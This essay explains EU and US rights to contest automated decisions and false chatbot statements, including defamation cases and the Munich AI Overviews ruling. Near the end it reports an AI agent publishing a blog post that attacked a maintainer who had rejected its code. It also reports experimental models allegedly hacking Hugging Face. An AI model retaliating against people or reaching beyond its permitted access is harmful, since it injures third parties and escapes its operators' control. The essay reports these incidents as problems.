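The applicant worked for Poste Italiane, Italy's postal company. She applied for a loan through a portal that Deutsche Bank provides for Poste's staff, and the bank refused her. In January 2024 she complained that the bank had entered her existing financial commitments and net income on a platform where her employer's loan staff could read them (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*). The bank had promised in its privacy notice to send Poste only the outcome.

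In their contracts, Poste and the bank had each described the other as a *processor*, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. The Garante found that both were independent controllers, because each used the data for its own purposes, so each should have named the other as a recipient in its privacy notice. The regulator rejected Poste's argument that it had kept its notice short because of "privacy fatigue". It fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000, according to imgpress' *Prestiti BancoPosta sanzione di 48mila euro a Poste Italiane* (2026).

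In *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (Contestability, 2026), the researcher Kerry Thornhill connects the decisions with the problem of knowing whom to ask. According to the bank, applicants receive only the final outcome, through Poste, and see nothing of the analysis of their creditworthiness. An applicant whose notice mentions only Poste would therefore send her questions to the company that didn't make the decision. Thornhill adds that the Garante did not find that anyone had automated a decision, and did not discuss Article 15 or Article 22. The case is therefore not a precedent on the right to contest, but an applicant refused by software could easily face the same obstacle.

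Both companies erased the applicant's data during the investigation, as she had asked. Her request was sensible for someone who didn't want her employer's staff to know about her debts, but erasure could destroy the evidence needed to contest the refusal. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal would do better to get a copy of her data first.

### Enforcement, and how rarely anyone litigates the right to contest

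Someone who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to a regulator, sue the controller and claim compensation, but these routes are slow. The Garante took two years and nine months to decide the Poste complaint. The CJEU ruled in CK's case more than five years after she won her final judgment. The Vienna court then still had to work out what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her, and none of the rulings in those years had addressed whether she could afford €10 a month.

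Courts have very rarely ruled on the right to contest itself. Nearly all the leading cases have concerned the steps that come before it. OQ asked SCHUFA for access to her data and the erasure of entries, CK wanted an explanation, and the drivers' cases against Uber and Ola were largely about whether software had made the decisions. Neither of the CJEU's judgments on credit scoring settles how a reviewer must handle an objection, or when a careless review breaches Article 22(3).

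Rulings are lacking partly because people need information before they can say much about what went wrong, and controllers often resist giving it to them. Few people would go to court over a phone contract in any case. Some controllers may also settle good objections quietly, so we can't tell from the lack of rulings whether the reviews work well or most people give up.

Regulators can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board announced that it had selected a topic for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. The title of *Actualité du CEPD*, from the French regulator CNIL, describes the topic as recruitment using AI. *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 blog post from Privacy Track, describes it as automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI-driven tools, and counts the action as the Board's sixth.

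The EDPB lists earlier actions on public bodies' use of cloud services, data protection officers, the right of access and the right to erasure, and its *GDPR enforcement* page adds the 2026 action on transparency and information duties. The 2027 action will therefore be the first to focus on automated decisions. Regulators joined the 2026 action voluntarily, so if the same applies in 2027, coverage will depend on which countries take part.

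Regulators could learn a lot by asking employers how many people contest a rejection and how many succeed. If an employer's software rejected 20,000 applicants and only 12 contested the result, the regulator should check whether the others knew they could. If 400 contested and none succeeded, it should look at what the reviewers were doing. A recruitment inquiry's findings about what counts as a real review could also apply to landlords.

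### What the tenant could ask for

Suppose the tenant lives in the EU and the landlord's agent rejects everyone who scores below 60. The landlord has then made a solely automated decision about her, and after SCHUFA the screening company probably has too. She could make these requests:

| Request | Whom to ask | GDPR article | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the landlord used a score, and who supplied it | Landlord | 15(1) | An answer before he lets the apartment |
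| A copy of her file and the source of the eviction record | Screening company | 15(1) and 15(3) | The source, if the company has no record of it |
| An explanation of the 53 | Screening company | 15(1)(h) | The size of the penalty, if a regulator or court accepts that it is secret |
| Correction of the file, and notice to those who received the false record | Screening company | 16 and 19 | Correction of the data broker's copy |
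| A review of the refusal by a person | Landlord | 22(3) | A reviewer from outside the landlord's business |

She needs to write to both the screening company and the landlord, because only the company can delete the eviction from its file and raise her score to 78, and only the landlord can decide to accept her despite the 53. While the company checks her claim, she can use Article 18 to make it restrict its use of the disputed record, which should keep the eviction out of new reports. Under Article 19, the company must pass a correction on to those who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It doesn't have to notify the broker that supplied the record, so she would have to contact the broker herself.

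Her right to a human reviewer is less certain at the screening company than at the landlord's office. She has no contract with the company and probably never gave it her explicit consent. The contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the company might argue that her prospective lease with the landlord is enough. If that argument succeeds, the company owes her the safeguards in Article 22(3). If it fails, and no national law authorises the score, the company should not have made the decision.

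If the eviction were really hers, she could still contest the 25-point penalty, and the landlord would have to consider her argument. But an explanation of the procedure and principles behind a score doesn't have to include evidence that people with evictions are worse tenants. Thornhill likewise leaves open whether knowing whom to ask is enough for someone who wants to contest a standard as well as the data.

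With the false record, she has a good chance of getting her score corrected but a much smaller chance of getting this apartment. Article 82 allows her to claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, but she would have to show that she lost the apartment because of the breach. If eight other people had applied, the landlord could reply that he might have chosen one of them anyway.

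## Rights when a human takes the final decision

Suppose the landlord's agent starts reading every file, phones previous landlords and sometimes accepts people who score below 60. She has no reason to doubt the eviction recorded in the tenant's file, so she rejects the tenant. Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't cover this refusal, because a human had a meaningful part in it. The tenant can still see her data and have it corrected, but she loses the right to contest the refusal itself, even though it was based on the same false record.

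An operator can add a human sign-off and argue that Article 22 no longer applies. A token sign-off isn't enough, but an applicant who gets a letter with a person's name on it can't tell what that person did, and few people will go to court to find out. Some newer laws give people rights when AI influenced a decision, even if a person made the final decision. These laws differ in how much influence they require and which rights they give.

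### The AI Act: an explanation but no review

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an operator (a "deployer" in the Act) makes a decision about someone "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision doesn't have to be based solely on that output, so the article can apply when a human makes the decision. As in Article 22 of the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

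Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes recruitment and the management of workers, university admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. It does not mention tenant screening. A private landlord's score would probably count only if it measured creditworthiness, and a formula whose weights somebody set by hand may not be AI under the Act. A tenant scored by such a formula could easily fall outside Article 86 on both grounds.

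A covered person can ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might reply that software rated the applicant a high risk, that a loan officer read her file, and that two missed payments counted most against her. It's less clear whether the bank must explain how the software arrived at its rating. The Act's preamble supports a fuller answer, since it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

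Article 86 doesn't oblige the bank to do anything after explaining its decision. If the missed payments were someone else's, the applicant would know what to dispute, but she would have to rely on another law, such as the GDPR, which gives her the right to correct data about her. She can also complain to the national authority that supervises the AI Act, but the authority has no duty to reopen her loan application.

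### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes this to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it and, going by the text, it already applies.

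An operator could still resist a request made today by arguing that Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. This argument is not very strong, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and a court could rely on that list without the postponed rule.

The Act's exemption for older systems is a more serious obstacle. Article 111 generally exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless the design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the amendments by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that this date has moved to match the new deadline. Read literally, the exemption means Article 86 wouldn't cover most recruitment software now in use, and some of it could remain exempt after December 2027.

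Article 26(11) requires operators of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to such a system. This duty is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it does not apply until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists it among the provisions to which the amendment gave a fixed date. For sixteen months, a rejected job applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation of AI's role in the decision, even though the Act does not yet require anyone to tell him that AI had a role.

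### Stronger rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people who find work through companies such as Uber, including the self-employed. Its rights apply to any decision that significantly affects them and is "taken or supported by" an automated system, such as one about their pay, assignments or account. Uber's argument that employees in Kraków made the final decision would not help it under the directive, because the software at least supported those employees' decisions.

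Platforms must tell workers in advance which systems they use, the main parameters of those systems and how much each one matters. Under Article 11, a worker can get an explanation of a particular decision and talk to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

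The worker can also ask for a review. The platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply, compared with the one to three months the GDPR allows. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account.

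The directive comes closest to giving people everything they need to contest an output, though only in one sector. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A directive binds governments and does not by itself create duties for private companies, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline can't enforce Article 11 directly against a platform. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, which may help the courier somewhat.

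### Colorado: a presumption that the score mattered

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement in May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When he signed it, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay that date.

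Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people rights when software "materially influences" an important decision about them. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law covers housing, jobs, education, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies to software that uses "computation", with or without machine learning, so the tenant's four-term formula would probably count.

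An operator must give notice before using such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the operator has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then have inaccurate data corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". These requirements are much more specific than the GDPR's "human intervention". If the tenant supplied the court file, a reviewer following these rules would have to look at it.

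But operators have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer has to review only the rejected applicants who ask, which weakens any argument it might make that there are too many to review. If it rejects 5,000 applicants, 2% of them ask and each review takes 20 minutes, the work comes to about 33 hours, which seems reasonable for a company that hires on that scale.

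The law has other weaknesses. It doesn't require anyone to correct a score, so the tenant could have the eviction removed and still depend on the reviewer to disregard the score of 53. It excludes technology for preventing fraud, so it doesn't protect many of the people whom software wrongly flags. It also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, although a chatbot that leaves a year of experience out of its summary of a CV could keep the applicant from getting an interview, as a low score could.

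Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and operators usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, criticises the lack of a right to sue and the number of exempt industries.

The attorney general also had to write detailed rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that the attorney general released a first draft in August 2026 and asked the public to choose between two tests of influence. The choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. A revised draft in October presumed that an output about a person had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it.

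In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the draft rules would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. He argued that this treated correlation as causation. He also wanted to exclude tools that apply fixed, human-set rules, such as thresholds. That exclusion would have exempted much tenant screening, probably including CrimSAFE, the program that flagged Mikhail Arroyo.

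Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on recruitment, that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. Under the adopted text, an output that ranks, scores or classifies someone is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the operator reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Staney mentions no requirement that the decision match the output. To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence about the decision-maker, such as what else they considered, how long they spent and whether they had the power to reject the output.

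Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the employer has the records, as Uber did in the Amsterdam case.

The statute requires operators to describe the software's role but doesn't mention reasons. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required them to state the principal reasons specifically and disclose any score behind them. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises an October comment on the revised draft in which Kerry Thornhill explains why this detail matters. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If he learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve,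 he can check the record or question the criterion.

### California: close to the European gap

California's rules also apply from January 2027, but they cover far fewer decisions. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, the software must "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". A human is involved only if they meet all of these conditions:

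- They know how to interpret and use the output.
- They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is close to the GDPR test and leaves a similar gap, because the rules no longer apply once a business can show that its reviewer meets the conditions. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, pointed to California's test when it urged Colorado to raise its own threshold. California also exempts most small businesses, so a landlord with a few apartments would usually be exempt even if software made all his decisions.

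People covered by the rules get a fuller notice than people in Colorado, including which categories of data affect the output and what part a human plays. They can ask how the software processed their data, what output it produced and how the business used it. The business must also let them either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. This last duty has exceptions, including one for software that only assesses applicants' ability to do a job, if it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

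### The laws compared, and a recruiter who follows the ranking

| Law | Trigger | Notice | Reasons | Review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision "based solely on automated processing" | Yes | Procedure and principles applied | Human intervention and a right to contest | Regulator, court, compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system | From December 2027 | AI's role and main elements of the decision | None | Complaint to a supervisory authority |
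| Platform Work Directive | Decision "taken or supported by" an automated system | Yes, with main parameters | Explanation, and written reasons for serious decisions | Written reply within two weeks | Correction or compensation |
| Colorado | "Non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome | Yes, may be a public notice | Software's role, within 30 days | Where "commercially reasonable" | Correction of data; attorney general only |
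| California | Output used "without human involvement" | Yes, before use | How the software processed the data, on request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | State enforcement |

Suppose an employer's software ranks 40 applicants for each vacancy and a recruiter picks five to interview. For 98 of the last 100 vacancies, she interviewed exactly the software's top five. One applicant came 23rd because the software counted only four of his sixteen months of relevant experience.

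The agreement rate of 98 in 100 would mean much less if it counted applicants instead of vacancies. If an employer hires one of 100 applicants and the recruiter picks someone other than the software's favourite, she and the software still agree on rejecting the other 98, so she could reach that rate without looking at the ranking.

Even when it counts vacancies, the figure doesn't show how she worked. If the employer's logs show that she opened only the eight highest-ranked CVs each time, she may have chosen carefully among those eight, but nobody read the CV of the applicant ranked 23rd. Human involvement can therefore be meaningful for some applicants and absent for others in the same round of hiring.

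Under the GDPR, the rejected applicant has a good argument that the decision was solely automated, but he would need the logs to make it. If the recruiter had read all 40 CVs with an open mind, the applicant would probably lose, even with the same match rate.

Under the AI Act, the applicant doesn't need to prove that nobody read his CV. Annex III includes recruitment, and although the Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, it doesn't exempt those that profile people, as this software does. If Article 86 covers a system of this age, the employer must explain the ranking's role and the main elements of the employer's decision. The applicant might then discover the missing year, but the employer wouldn't have to reconsider him. The Platform Work Directive would also give him a review, but only if the employer were a platform recruiting people such as couriers or drivers.

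In Colorado, the ranking counts as influential as soon as the recruiter reviews it, unless the employer can show otherwise. Given the logs, the employer would find that very hard to show for an applicant whose CV she never opened. He could have the record of his experience corrected and ask for a review. In California, the employer would struggle to show that the recruiter had analysed "any other relevant information" about him, so the rules would probably apply. He could then find out how the software had used his data, but he might not be able to appeal because of the exception for hiring tools.

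Colorado therefore offers the applicant the most, provided a review is commercially reasonable and happens in time. The employer has 30 days to tell him about the software's part in the decision and may have filled the job by then.

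## People who are not the subject of any decision

To challenge an output, a person needs *notice* (some way to learn of it), *standing* (the right to bring a challenge), and a *remedy* if the challenge succeeds. People who are not the subject of a decision usually lack at least one of these. The job applicant whom the software ranked 23rd could point to a decision about him, but someone whom a chatbot describes falsely to another person has no decision to contest. When a tenant is refused, the decision also affects the tenant's child, but only the parent can contest it.

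### False statements by chatbots

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a story in which he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection regulator. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. The organisation asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the story and adjust its model, and suggested a fine.

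Jansen reported in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* in October 2026 that Ireland's regulator was now handling the complaint. The article also suggests that a false AI-generated statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would probably count as personal data, since it read like a summary of a real criminal case.

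Holmen found the story only because he asked the chatbot about himself. If an employer had asked instead, nobody would have had to tell him. Checking for yourself is also unreliable, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a false statement appears in 1 of every 200 answers about a man, and 1,000 people ask about him in a month. About five of them will see it. If he asks ten times himself, he has a 95% chance of missing it, and he would have to ask about 139 times to have an even chance of finding it.

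Defamation law gives such people standing without any decision, because it protects anyone whose reputation suffers from a false statement to someone else. The other requirements are harder to meet. Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out:

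- A reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and within an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
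- He admitted that he had suffered no damage. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things. The court replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

This was a weak case, so it is a poor guide to stronger ones. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such lawsuits are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat them, and that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged its care. The disclaimers also warn the wrong person. Riehl could discount what he read, but Walters took no part in the conversation and could not attach a warning to it.

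English law might produce the same result for a different reason. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that a claimant in England must prove serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when only a few users have seen a statement and the chatbot's answers vary between users.

Later American claimants have done better, at least in the early stages. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck also claims, based on what the chatbot told him, that Google deliberately biased its AI against him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, treats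 this claim as a new theory for proving actual malice. The judge thought it too early to rule the theory out, but a chatbot that produces false accusations can presumably also produce a false account of its own programming.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely reported that he was serving a life sentence for murder (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. In October Keene added an allegation that the false claims had continued until late September, long after he told Google about them. If he can prove this, Google will find it harder to argue that it didn't know about them.

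Businesses can sometimes prove losses more easily. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, wrote to Google that false statements had cost it $24.7 million in 2024. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had waited too long after receiving the letter to move the company's case out of state court.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

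German courts have been more receptive. In LG München I (2026), two Munich publishers found that a Google search for a company name and "Betrugsmasche" (scam) returned an AI Overview with the accusation that they tricked customers into subscriptions. Google's search box had suggested adding "Betrugsmasche". The overview linked the publishers to unrelated dubious companies, and none of the web pages it cited made that link.

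The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Both publishers had standing because the overview named them. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it answered the question in new words and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google therefore couldn't use the legal protection for companies that only host or list other people's content. The judges also rejected the argument that users could check the links; a newspaper is likewise liable for its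 headlines even though readers can check them.

One of the court's reasons applies to most people a chatbot misdescribes. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the web pages, because those owners hadn't written the false statements. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to hold responsible for a statement that took some research to disprove.

The burden of proof also helped the publishers. Google had to show that the damaging factual statements were true, and customer complaints on review sites were not enough. But the publishers lost on the statement that they worked with a debt collector, because the court didn't consider it damaging enough to shift the burden to Google and the publishers had offered no evidence against it.

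The ruling is interim, and Google is challenging it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) finds similar reasoning in decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. Germany's Federal Court of Justice can settle the question if the Hamm case reaches it.

The Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than they seem to. The publishers sought an order for Google to stop, which doesn't require fault under German law, whereas Walters sought damages and had to prove fault. The courts do seem to disagree about whether it matters that a reader could have checked the output.

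### Why a model is harder to correct than a record

The screening company can correct the tenant's file by deleting one entry and recomputing her score, but a language model has no entry for Holmen. It generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, using billions of numbers set during training, and the same numbers help generate answers about everyone else. The murder story may never have appeared in the training data. Jansen stresses that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of someone else's mistake, so a search of the data might find nothing to delete.

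OpenAI could train the model further to make the story less likely to appear, as noyb wants, but this might change other answers and wouldn't guarantee that the story never returned. noyb argues that nobody can be sure of removing it without retraining the whole model. Even a retrained model could generate a false story about him committing a different crime.

Companies often filter a model's output instead of correcting the model. In April 2024, noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT, which had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could block the data on certain prompts but couldn't correct it. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. The filter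 kept the false story from most users, but it also blocked true answers about Hood and about anyone who shared his name. It would presumably have missed an answer that called him only "the mayor".

Letting the chatbot search the web can help too. ChatGPT now does this when someone asks about a person, and it has stopped producing the murder story about Holmen. But the Munich overviews also drew on web pages, and the mistake came from combining pages about different companies.

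Whether hiding a false statement is legally enough depends partly on what a model contains. noyb argues that the GDPR covers false data inside a system even if no user sees it. But Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data at all. In December of that year, the European Data Protection Board decided that the answer depends on the model.

The Munich order avoids this dispute because it concerns only what Google publishes. Google must not repeat the statements, but it can decide how to prevent them. By the time of the ruling, the overviews had changed, and some warned users not to confuse the publishers with the dubious companies. The court still issued the order because Google had given no binding promise and couldn't rule out that its software would generate the old text again. That seems right for outputs that vary, since one answer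 without the statements is weak evidence that later answers will also omit them.

### Content that other people post

If a person posts the false statement on a platform, EU law provides a much fuller procedure. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives rights to the person who reports content as well as the person who posted it. Suppose someone uploads an AI-generated video in which a shop owner appears to insult a disabled customer:

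1. Under Article 16, the shop owner can report the video to the company that hosts it, whether or not she has an account. She has to explain why it is illegal and where to find it. The company must tell her what it decides, whether it used automated means and how she can challenge the decision.
2. If the company removes or restricts the video, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader a statement of reasons. This must include the facts it relied on, the law or rule that the video broke and any use of automation.
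3. Under Article 20, whichever of them is unhappy with the decision has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't leave the answer to software alone.
4. Under Article 21, either can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover people like the shop owner, because the platform's decision is formally about the uploader's video. She still gets most of the same protections, but fewer than the uploader does. If the platform leaves the video up, it must tell her, but it doesn't have to give her the detailed statement of reasons that the uploader would receive if it took the video down. She must also find the video herself, and the complaint and dispute procedures don't apply to most small platforms.

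The DSA's rules for hosts cover information that users supply. If an AI Overview is Google's own statement, Google loses a host's protection from liability, but the people the Overview describes probably can't use Articles 16 to 21 against Google. They would have to use whatever form the company offers or go to court, as the publishers did. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring AI companies to handle complaints about their own outputs as hosts must handle complaints about users' content.

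US law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes a narrow exception by requiring platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* cites a suit filed against xAI in January 2026 as a sign that defamation claims may extend beyond text to images that a company's own AI creates.

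### Dependants, neighbours and groups

The tenant's child loses a home because of data about someone else. Most rights in the GDPR belong to the data subject, so the child can't demand the file or contest the refusal. Article 82 offers compensation to "any person" who has suffered damage from a breach of the regulation. A lawyer could argue that this includes the child, but compensation wouldn't get the family the apartment.

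Usually the parent will contest the refusal for both of them. Carmen Arroyo could act for her son as his conservator. The Arkansas relatives who covered the lost care hours had no such role. If a recipient was too ill or frightened to appeal, a daughter who had given up work to look after him couldn't necessarily appeal in her own name.

Neighbours have a further problem: the harm to them may not come from data about a particular person. If software marks a street as high-risk and police stop more people there, every resident is affected, but the data may consist only of addresses and past crimes. Other areas of law sometimes help. For example, the Dutch conservation group that challenged the nitrogen software relied on its standing in environmental law, not on data about its members.

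Article 80 of the GDPR lets a data subject authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf, and to claim compensation where national law allows. Member states may also let organisations bring complaints and lawsuits without anyone's authorisation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German consumer association with such a right could sue Meta without identifying a particular victim.

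These powers have limits. An organisation always needs the data subject's authorisation to claim compensation. Article 80 doesn't mention the right to contest an automated decision with the controller, so a tenant who wants help contesting one has to appoint a representative under ordinary law. The organisation must also allege a breach of data subjects' rights, so it can't use these powers on behalf of a child whose only complaint is that the family lost its home.

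An EU directive on representative actions also lets approved bodies bring collective lawsuits. noyb launched its first collective redress project in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025 out now!*. It has since sent the credit agency SCHUFA a formal warning, announced that it will seek an injunction, and opened a list for people interested in a class action, according to noyb's *‘Shadow database’ scandal*. Austria's Supreme Court ruled that another credit agency, CRIF, had unlawfully collected data from address publishers. According to noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof*, this clears the way for a class action on behalf of millions of people.

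Collective cases work best against a practice that affects everyone in the same way, such as the collection of data from address publishers or the 25-point penalty for evictions. They can't establish whose eviction is recorded in a particular tenant's file. They also depend on organisations with limited capacity and on slow authorities. noyb's website lists 890 cases, 408 of them still pending.

### Strangers on whom an AI agent acts

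An AI agent's actions can harm someone even if nobody asked it about them. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The project wanted a human to take responsibility for code contributions, so in February 2026 he rejected one from an agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

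Shambaugh at least knew about the post, because the agent linked to it in the public discussion of its code, but he had nobody to complain to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could simply switch it off for him. Someone who claimed to be its operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the post. That may be true, but the operator had chosen to let it publish without review.

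A second mistake had a much quicker remedy. In an article about the dispute, the news site Ars Technica published quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. He pointed this out, and the editors withdrew the article and apologised. He could reach them because their names and contact details were on the site.

Several researchers want to make agents' operators reachable too. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, like an aircraft's registration number. Someone dealing with the instance could look up information about it, including whom to contact if it malfunctions. In a case like Shambaugh's, the maintainer would send the identifier and the blog post to a registry, which would forward his complaint to the operator. The registry could keep the operator's name confidential unless a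 court ordered otherwise.

This would work only if agents carried identifiers. People who run agents on their own computers could leave the identifiers out or copy someone else's. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent that uses an ordinary account may look like a person. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, so a maintainer would know that an AI system had written to him, but not who was running it.

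Knowing who the operator is isn't always enough either. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public when its experimental models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In that case, the company was known and a state attorney general took it to court. A volunteer whose reputation suffers from a blog post is unlikely to get that kind of help, so an identifier would help him most if the operator also had a duty to answer complaints.

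### Who should have standing

The best argument for wider standing is that the affected person often has the evidence. Only Holmen and those who know him could tell that the story about his children was false, and a user who reads such a story has little reason to check it. The Munich court's test, whether an output names or otherwise identifies someone, is a sensible minimum for false statements. It is easy to apply and doesn't let everyone with an opinion about a politician complain on the politician's behalf.

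Some laws protect fewer people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a US credit agency had compared first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly flagged 8,185 people. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses. The others lacked standing because nobody outside the company had seen their false labels. That limit is reasonable for damages but bad for corrections, because it is much better to remove such a label before a landlord sees it.

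Wider standing would attract vexatious claims. A politician convicted of bribery could have his staff object to every accurate answer about the conviction. The DSA offers a model by requiring platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop handling reports from people who often submit obviously unfounded ones. Huang and Grote's two standards of evidence would also help, because the politician's objection might trigger a review without overturning the answer.

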